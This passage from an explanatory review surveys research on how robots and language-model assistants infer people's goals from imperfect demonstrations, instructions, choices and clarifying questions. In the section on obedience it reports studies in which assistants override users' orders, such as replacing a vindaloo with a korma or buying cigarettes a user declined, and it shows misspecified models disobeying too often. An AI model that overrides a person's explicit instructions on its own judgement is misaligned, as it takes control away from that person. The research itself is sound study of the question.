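Milli and Dragan then tested robots on the 60 people's demonstrations. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching did worse with literal people than a literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, the robot that expected teaching did better, so the problem was that real people taught differently from the model.

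Part of the explanation is that some participants hardly taught at all. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were simply doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were supposed to teach. When the researchers simulated teachers with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that used the pedagogic model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic model's robot would still have been more accurate, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that the study did not identify.

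A mixed model predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's inferences. Better predictions don't always help, because an action that makes sense under only one goal reveals that goal even if the robot is wrong about how often people take it.

Relying on a code is even riskier. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) returns to the case of a robot that helps someone who is still learning which options are good. If she uses her requests purely as signals, the pair can achieve the best possible results, but if the robot decodes the signals differently from how she meant them, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

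Another approach is to improve the teachers. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) notes that successful demonstrations can differ greatly in how much a robot learns from them. It trains novices before they record demonstrations, then tests their teaching immediately and again two months later.

### Agreeing on a meaning in one round

A literal robot can also leave a person unable to make herself understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this with building blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A woman and a robot have placed one block on top of another, and each will now add one more, the woman first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

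Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants the wide shape. If she does, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both positions are equally good, so a literal person picks each half the time. A literal robot that sees a block at the side therefore raises its probability for the wide shape only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape.

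She cannot get the wide shape, whatever she does. In general, a starting probability of b can rise to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes she is. This limit is below one half whenever b is below one third.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add one round of reasoning about how the person and the robot will interpret each other's behaviour. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put her block on top, because this reveals her goal, whereas a block at the side might confuse a literal robot. The robot can therefore take a block at the side as a sign that she wants the wide shape. The top is as good as the side for building a tall shape, so signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round finds an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the total reward. The calculation is also fast enough to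 do during the task.

The new reading has a price if she isn't signalling. Assuming that one person in five really wants the wide shape, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Robot that expects signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Person who signals | 80% | 100% |

The figure is 60% because a literal person who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wide shape. In this example, the robot that expects signals does better overall only if more than half of people send them.

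Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to the worry about wrong models by arguing that their robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is an advantage because someone who learns the signal can always get the shape she wants, while nothing she could learn would help her with the literal robot. However, the method does not yet cover cases where one action is the best signal for several goals, and they tested it only in calculations for the block example, without human participants.

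### Combining instructions with actions

Most people who wanted the wide shape would say so. But instructions are often incomplete, because people mention only what they need from the listener. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied how an observer can combine a person's instructions with their actions. They used a version of the maze with gems, keys and locked doors in which a person tries to reach one of four gems with a robot's help.

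In one scene, the person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door. The yellow and blue gems are closer to the blue door, so her request makes it much more likely that she wants one of those two, even though she doesn't name a gem. Her later movements show which one she wants.

The model multiplies the evidence from both sources:

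P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan) × P(actions | plan)

For each goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and the robot and identifies the steps the person might ask for, such as unlocking a door. A language model, GPT-3, then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to use the person's words. It calculates the probability of the person's actions by assuming noisy rationality.

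Ying and colleagues showed 120 people animations of such scenes. Half of the participants also saw the instruction. At several points, participants selected every gem they thought was likely to be the goal. The table shows the average probability their answers implied for the true goal.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
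| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helped most at the start, when an assistant has the most time to use it, and made little difference by the end. But it rarely identified the goal by itself, so the assistant still needed to see the person's actions. The model's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.965 when both the model and the people had the instruction, and at 0.925 when neither did.

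These conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote every instruction to fit the person's plan, so nobody asked for the wrong door. The model also treats the person and the robot as a single mind with a shared plan, although a robot that already knew the plan would need no instructions. Ying and colleagues accept this simplification, which avoids reasoning about what the person and the robot believe about each other.

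*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) turned the observer into an assistant that acts on its inferences. This assistant identified goals much more accurately and helped more efficiently than a system that followed instructions literally, one that used actions alone, or OpenAI's GPT-4V. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to language-model assistants that can also ask the person what they mean.

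### Helping when there are too many goals to list

Earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals, but in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block adds one point to the pair's shared score, whoever makes it, and each incorrect change subtracts one.

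A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding how to help. Its neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these estimates to search through possible sequences of actions.

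Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3% and left the person with 241.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with each of these assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7, and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how well it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others, because it had learned to treat the broken block as evidence about the whole house.

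Here too, the assistant's performance depended on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated people, then tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with simulated people who were rational or noisily rational did worst, and those trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players did best. An assistance game therefore doesn't have to assume that people teach perfectly, or even act rationally, if its designers can supply a realistic model of how people behave.

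The blueprint gave every participant a complete, fixed goal, but someone designing her own house may not know how high she wants the walls until she sees them. For people who haven't settled on a goal, an assistant could try to help without inferring one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes this approach with an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer.

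### Learning to cooperate from scratch

AssistanceZero learned from a model of people before it worked with real ones. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how well a person and an assistant can do if they have to develop a shared code as they go. In each round, the person has a goal and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see their shared reward.

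The paper measures the success of the person and the assistant by *assistance regret*, which compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Trying every pair to find the best one is impractical even in small games. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players. These guarantee an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's average, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero over many rounds. If the best pair averages 0.9 a round, the guarantee approaches 0.57.

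This fraction is typical of problems with diminishing returns. We can think of the assistant's policy as a list of conventions, such as making tea when the person taps a mug. The more conventions there are, the less a new one adds, because the person can often already get something close to what she wants.

The simplest problem of this kind is to choose k items one at a time, always taking the one that adds most. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set, so after k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains. This limit is 0.35 when k is 10, and it rises towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as k grows. The result is therefore always at least 63% as good as the best set.

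The algorithms for assistance games are more complicated, but they guarantee the same fraction. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger one unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are identical, which most computer scientists doubt. This limits only what an algorithm can guarantee, so a pair may do much better in an ordinary game.

The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the person and the assistant start with a shared rule for turning sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 without the shared rule and 0.01 with it.

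These guarantees hold only if the person follows her part of the algorithm and the assistant learns how good each result was for her. Her goals may change from round to round, but only in an order fixed before the game begins. The paper proves that learning faces fundamental limits if her goals can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The guarantees therefore do not cover an assistant that can change what a person wants, as when Bob came to believe in conspiracy theories.

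### When to infer and when to obey

An assistant that treats instructions as evidence of a goal will sometimes disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when disobeying is better for the person. Suppose a woman has ordered mild curries for months and one evening selects a vindaloo. An obedient assistant would order the vindaloo, but one that infers her goal may conclude that she selected it by mistake and order a korma.

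Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is right, doing what is best according to its average estimate of the person's reward function is never worse on average than obeying her, and is better unless she always gives the best order. Any gain has to come from disobeying, because a robot that follows every order does exactly as well as those orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, but the longer this takes, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

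A wrong model can reverse this result. If the vindaloo was for a guest and the robot doesn't consider guests, it will spoil the dinner. In simulations where ten features determined the value of each option, robots that left some out disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Hadfield-Menell's thesis adds that a robot with an incomplete model of someone's preferences can go on making such mistakes indefinitely. Robots that also considered irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but eventually did as well as possible. So it is safer for a robot to consider too many features than too few.

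Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it finds the reward function that makes that order alone most probable, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under that function. Nearly every order is the best one under some reward function, so the robot should almost always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this method improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

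The proof also requires a correct model of how the person makes mistakes, so its guarantee does not cover a robot that treats systematic deviations as random error. Suppose the man who wants to quit smoking orders cigarettes on nine days and tells the robot on the tenth not to buy any. Such a robot would treat the tenth order as the mistake and buy them anyway, though obeying would have served him better. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

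### People who do not want to be understood

In an assistance game, a person has no reason to keep her goal secret, because the assistant uses what it learns only to serve her. Real systems often serve someone else as well. For example, if a shop's assistant learns how much a customer wants a coat, the shop might offer her a smaller discount.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) provides evidence that people adapt their behaviour to systems that learn from it. In an online experiment, participants behaved significantly differently depending on what the researchers told them about how a recommendation algorithm worked and whether they would receive personalised recommendations. In a survey afterwards, they said they also adapted their behaviour on real platforms, both to help the algorithm and to hide information from it.

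Behaviour meant to teach a system what to show can look the same as behaviour meant to hide an interest. A man who enjoys celebrity gossip may skip it because he doesn't want it to fill his feed, or because he doesn't want anyone to know he likes it. A system that takes his behaviour literally will infer in both cases that he dislikes gossip. This mistake gives him what he wants if he was trying to keep gossip out of his feed, but if he was hiding his interest, he may miss something he would have enjoyed in private.

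A system that considers that people may hide what they like should learn less from what they avoid. Suppose half of all users like gossip, and those who dislike it skip a gossip story with probability 0.95. If those who like it skip the story with probability 0.2, a skip lowers the probability that a user likes gossip from 50% to 17%. If half of those who like gossip hide it by skipping the story with probability 0.9, and the other half still skip it with probability 0.2, the probability falls only to 37%.

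Such a system would estimate his tastes more accurately, which is what he was trying to prevent. If it then shows him gossip on a screen that his family can see, it will have correctly inferred that he likes gossip but ignored his wish not to have it shown there.

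## How well language models infer goals from imperfect behaviour

Most of the assistants described so far relied on a model of people that their designers had written down. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn from a vast amount of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. But when a language model interprets what a user has done, its answer still depends on unstated assumptions about how people act. Researchers can test these assumptions by describing someone's options and asking the language model what the person will choose, or by describing the choice and asking what the person wants.

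### Predicting what people will choose

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. At least 15 people had already chosen between the two gambles in each pair. A typical problem might offer $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The second option has the higher expected value, $50, but many people would take the $40.

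The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. More capable models generally predicted more rational choices. With step-by-step reasoning, the predictions of the smallest model in the study correlated with the rule at 0.57, and those of a larger model from the same family at 0.80.

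People's low figure means that they must have followed the rule much more closely in some problems than in others. If 70% of them had taken the better gamble in every problem, their choices would have correlated perfectly with the rule, so random slips alone don't explain the figure. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described one systematic pattern of deviation in 1979. People tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain, as with lottery tickets, but play safe when a gain is likely. With losses they do the reverse, insuring against unlikely ones and gambling to escape likely ones.

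Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions looked less rational but not much closer to people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated at 0.60 with people's choices and 0.41 with expected value. The best explanation Liu and colleagues found was that the model sometimes weighed the probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them. With reasoning, its correlation with people's choices rose only to 0.64, and its average squared error grew from 0.14 to 0.16. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

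### Agreeing with human judges

For the reverse task, Liu and colleagues used a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that someone had made between groups of sweets. The chosen group always included a particular sweet, X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. For example, taking X alone instead of two other sweets suggests a stronger liking than taking X when there was nothing else. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that applies Bayes' rule and assumes the chooser is noisily rational.

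The language models compared 1,081 pairs of choices. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with the rational model's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, its correlation with people's ranking was 0.87.

GPT-4o's interpretations of choices correlate at 0.97 with those of human onlookers. Neither comparison used a record of how much the chooser really liked X, so the correlation does not show that either the model or the onlookers are right. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than those others actually were, so human judges and language models may agree because they make the same mistake.

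Suppose a woman pays $15 to insure her camera against a 10% chance of loss. An onlooker who assumes she weighs probabilities correctly will infer that the camera is worth at least $150 to her. But if she treats a 10% chance as 20%, she would buy the insurance even if the camera were worth only $75 to her. A language model and a panel of human judges could both infer the $150 figure, and an assistant that relied on them might then advise her to pay too much for a replacement.

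*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of health behaviour, provides more direct evidence that language models and people share an error. Both were asked to predict how people described in short scenarios would behave. The models did as well as the human raters, but both sets of predictions differed from what real people had done. The paper attributes the difference to a gap between imagining behaviour and doing it. Some raters also said they would have needed to know more about the people.

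Liu and colleagues suggest training some models to match what people expect of each other, and other models to match what people actually do. An assistant that infers goals needs the second kind.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of either task with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence is mostly about models' own choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, presented in various ways. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the choice that pays most on average. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. Comparisons between related models suggested that this pattern comes from training in mathematical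 reasoning.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2, which accepted 99% of gambles that were worth more on average than the safe option and 3% of those worth less. These results don't show what the model would predict about someone else, because it could choose this way and still correctly predict that people don't.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models' estimates of how games would turn out with people's estimates and with the predictions of game theory. GPT-5's estimates matched game theory more closely than those of OpenAI's earlier o3, but matched people's estimates less closely, so a more capable model does not necessarily model ordinary people better. The researchers also found it harder to make GPT-5 respond like a novice player.

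The errors also take different forms. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini used details such as age and income to predict individuals' lottery choices, and predicted more cautious choices than people made. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of participants in business experiments. When demand for a product was stable, people overreacted to chance fluctuations, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0 means no overreaction. The models also overreacted, but less, scoring between 0.15 and 0.40. Telling a model to assume that people are less rational would not correct all these errors.

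### Learning one person's preferences

An assistant with access to its user's past choices depends less on assumptions about people in general. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested how well GPT-5, Gemini and Claude learn from such choices. A simulated customer repeatedly divided a budget of 100 between two investments, one of which would pay out, with each equally likely to be the one. The models received up to 125 of these decisions and then recommended how the customer should divide 25 new budgets.

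Two numbers described each customer. One measured risk aversion, or how quickly extra money loses its value to her. The other, β, measured disappointment aversion, the extra weight she gives to the worse outcome:

value = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1/(2 + β)

Here u is the value she puts on an amount of money. If β is 0, each outcome has a weight of one half. If β is 0.9, the worse outcome has a weight of 0.66, although it is no more likely than the better one.

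For a typical customer, with a β of 0.1, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal division on average after five past decisions. With more data, the risk aversion implied by the recommendations approached the true level, but the implied β stayed near 0 even after 125 decisions. This made little difference to that customer, because a β of 0.1 gives the worse outcome a weight of only 0.52. For customers with stronger disappointment aversion and little risk aversion, GPT-5 tended to split the budget evenly over a wide range of prices, even though the best division varied with the price.

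Three standard machine-learning methods and Claude recovered both numbers in most cases, so the data contained enough information to do so. GPT-5's difficulty was therefore a weakness of that model, which a designer could detect by running a simple statistical method on the same data. Gemini improved mainly for customers with high disappointment aversion.

The researchers calculated the best choice for each customer, so these customers never made a mistake. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn an unusual preference, but not whether it can tell a preference from an error. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar test, which nobody has yet run, with customers who give extra weight to the present. A model might learn how patient such a customer is in the long run without detecting this bias.

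### What clarifying questions add

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, studied people whose plans rest on false beliefs. In their example, a woman asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She gives no further instructions because she expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from her current account, which leaves her overdrawn.

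The researchers built 500 planning problems of this kind, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing satellites. In each, the person had several goals but had told the robot only some of them. She also had two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, and her plan would work only if those beliefs were true. A language model received a description of the real situation, her mistaken version of it, her plan and her stated goals. It then had to list all her goals.

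A person's plan is useful evidence of her goals because the final result she imagines includes everything she wants, but that result also includes side effects. If she plans to move a red block to reach a blue one, the red block ends up somewhere new, and the model has to infer whether she wanted it there.

None of the models asked questions unprompted. In a second round, the researchers told them to ask questions. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that knew the true goals, answered in the person's place. The table shows how often two small models, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, listed exactly the right goals.

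| Task | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, with questions | Qwen3.5, no questions | Qwen3.5, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making packed lunches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Directing planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Directing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a great deal with the blocks but made Qwen3.5 worse at the other four tasks. One reason is that it more often listed goals the person did not have (in 36% of its answers after asking questions, compared with 11% before). The wording of the instructions also mattered. With a second wording, asking questions helped Gemma 4 in all five tasks.

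Some of the DeepSeek model's answers were also poor. Some listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and others contained false claims, such as that the robot's incomplete list was complete. So the results partly measure how well one language model can answer another. They probably also understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do, since these models were small. On the other hand, the models were given the person's exact false beliefs, which a real assistant would have to discover.

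A person may also change her mind during the conversation without saying so. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built a test called Drift-Bench++ in which simulated users leave out requirements, state false premises or express themselves unclearly. Each question uses up some of their limited patience, and a wrong proposal uses up more. A question can also prompt a change of goal. For instance, asking a shopper about colour might make her reconsider it, and the assistant then has to find out that its information is out of date.

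The table shows how often assistants built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the task the user really wanted. The last column gives the result for the best of three assistants that the researchers designed themselves, which had aids such as a record of the user's requirements.

| Task | Never asks | Best of seven published methods | Best of the researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 53% | 56% | 58% |
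| Retail customer service | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| Airline customer service | 47% | 59% | 59% |

Asking the user questions helped much more in customer service, where the assistant changes orders and bookings, than in shopping. In retail customer service, an assistant that never asked succeeded 33% of the time after the user's goal had changed, while the best assistant succeeded 62% of the time. In shopping, one published method that asked questions succeeded in only 46% of tasks, fewer than an assistant that never asked.

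Unstated goals are hard for language models to infer, even when those goals stay the same. In *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026), GPT-5 recognised 79.5% of the intentions that simulated users expressed, but only 52.2% of those it had to infer from their circumstances and character. With longer histories, models still satisfied stated intentions about as well, but satisfied fewer of the unstated ones.

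### Inferring goals by watching

An assistant that can see what someone is doing can sometimes help before being asked. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded 348 people acting out everyday scenes while wearing glasses with cameras. In one scene, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and then looks at a different kind of item. The goal is to look up whether the second item can go in too. The 3,477 recordings came with other clues, many of them irrelevant, including invented calendars and messages.

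Human judges picked the right goal from four similar options 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. The models did much worse when they had no options to choose from. The best model on this version, GPT-4.1, scored 0.55 on a scale where a very relevant goal gets 1, a borderline one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0. Larger models scored higher within each family, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the model scores are probably out of date.

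The participants in this study acted out scripted scenes, so the right answer was known. But researchers had designed the scenes to make the goal clear, and nobody forgot what they were doing, gave in to temptation or misunderstood how recycling works. The 93% is therefore weak evidence of how well people or models would infer a goal from behaviour that runs against it.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to infer goals continuously from behaviour, without telling them the right answers. After watching someone for a while, the model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability q. Its reward in training is

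Σ q × ln(P(actions | goal) × P(goal)) − Σ q × ln q

The first sum favours goals that are plausible and make the person's actions likely. The second part favours spreading the probability over several goals. In the earlier example of the woman filling a kettle, P(actions | goal) × P(goal) was 0.45 for tea and 0.15 for pasta. A model that was certain of tea would get a reward of ln 0.45, or −0.80. The highest possible reward, −0.51, goes to a model that gives tea 0.75 and pasta 0.25, as Bayes' rule does. Training therefore teaches the model to approximate, in a single quick step, the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

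In a simulated household, an assistant using a trained four-billion-parameter model sped up a person's tasks by 19.1%. The speedup was 2.3% with the same model before training, 9.4% with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. The larger models had to answer without extended reasoning because the assistant had to keep up with the person. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup because they kept changing their predictions, so the assistant kept changing direction. The trained models gave speedups of 23% and 24.5%.

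Twelve people then controlled the main character in four of the household tasks. The trained model made them 19.7% faster and Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

MindZero needs no examples of correct goals, but it does need a model of how people act, which provides P(actions | goal). This model is a planning program in the grid world and another language model in the household. If that model assumes that people know where everything is and choose the best route, training will teach the assistant to assume the same. Without a prior over goals, the assistant can raise its reward by making every object in the house part of the goal, since almost any action then seems to serve it. Removing the prior reduced the household speedup from 19.1% to 17%.

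### What simulated users can show

Simulated users make these tests possible because researchers know exactly what those users want and can check an inferred goal against the true one. Researchers can also repeat a conversation with a different assistant and introduce one false belief or change of mind at a time. If an assistant cannot infer a user's goal under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it to infer a real person's.

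An assistant's success is harder to interpret when a language model plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, sounded too much alike, and showed too little frustration and ambiguity. As a result, assistants succeeded more often with them than with real people. Simulated customers also gave more positive feedback.

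The bias also varies, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran similar tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users understated assistants' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the language model that played the user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

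Language models also have trouble noticing when real people are unhappy. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models could predict feedback from users of a Chinese AI assistant, including signs of dissatisfaction such as repeating a request. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89.1% of the satisfactory answers but only 61.5% of the unsatisfactory ones. A model that the researchers trained on real user feedback identified 72.4% of the unsatisfactory answers, so training on such feedback can reduce this error.

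Tests of goal inference that use simulated users can also overstate how well an assistant would infer real people's goals. If the language models playing the user and the assistant both assume that people choose what is best for them, the assistant will infer the simulated user's goals well but would misjudge a real person who overweights small risks or gives in to temptation. Designers can add such flaws to the simulated user, as Drift-Bench++ does with unannounced changes of goal, but the test then covers only the flaws they thought of.

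Records of real conversations can at least show whether the flaws chosen for simulated users are common. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations with an AI agent in commercial use. Among those where two automated judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user said and wanted. These conversations also needed more work from the agent and received lower scores. This confirms that the problem is real, but it doesn't show that simulated users respond to questions as real ones do.

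The household experiment with MindZero is encouraging because speedups were almost the same with simulated people as with real ones, both for the trained model (19.1% and 19.7%) and for the untrained one (2.3% and 2.6%). But the participants were carrying out set tasks in a virtual home, so they had little opportunity for temptation or second thoughts. Simulation is probably most trustworthy for goals of this kind, where people's errors matter least.

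### Whether training supplies the missing assumptions

Behaviour alone cannot show which actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggested that language models might pick up people's shared judgements on this from human writing. The experiment with sweets suggests that they have picked up some of these judgements. An observer could explain every choice by supposing that the person hates sweets and always picks the worst option, but neither people nor GPT-4o interpreted the choices that way. With electric shocks, where human judgements departed further from the rational model, GPT-4o's ranking correlated more closely with people's (0.87) than with the rational model's (at most 0.74). GPT-4o had apparently learned something about how people interpret each other that the rational model leaves out.

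These judgements help because they can rule out absurd explanations. But a language model absorbs a mixture of judgements about what counts as a mistake and beliefs about how people behave. The beliefs can be false, as the gambles showed, and data can correct them. Liu and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a language model further on the same collection of gambles, after which it predicted people's choices about as well as specialised models did.

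No comparable data can correct a model's judgements about what counts as a mistake, because there is no record of true mistakes to train on. People also disagree about which actions are mistakes. Most would accept that someone who walks to a closed café has made one, and a language model can safely learn that from its training. But human writing contains conflicting opinions about whether the woman who scrolls until midnight is making a mistake. A model that adopts the most common view will impose it on users who don't share it, while one that adopts whatever view the user's wording suggests may give her different answers on different evenings.

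The model can ask her what she wants, and her answer is better evidence about her than the average opinion of strangers. But none of the models Sikes and Sreedharan tested chose to ask without instructions. The model also has to interpret her answer. If she says at eleven at night that she is happy to keep watching, she may not have changed her mind about wanting an early night.
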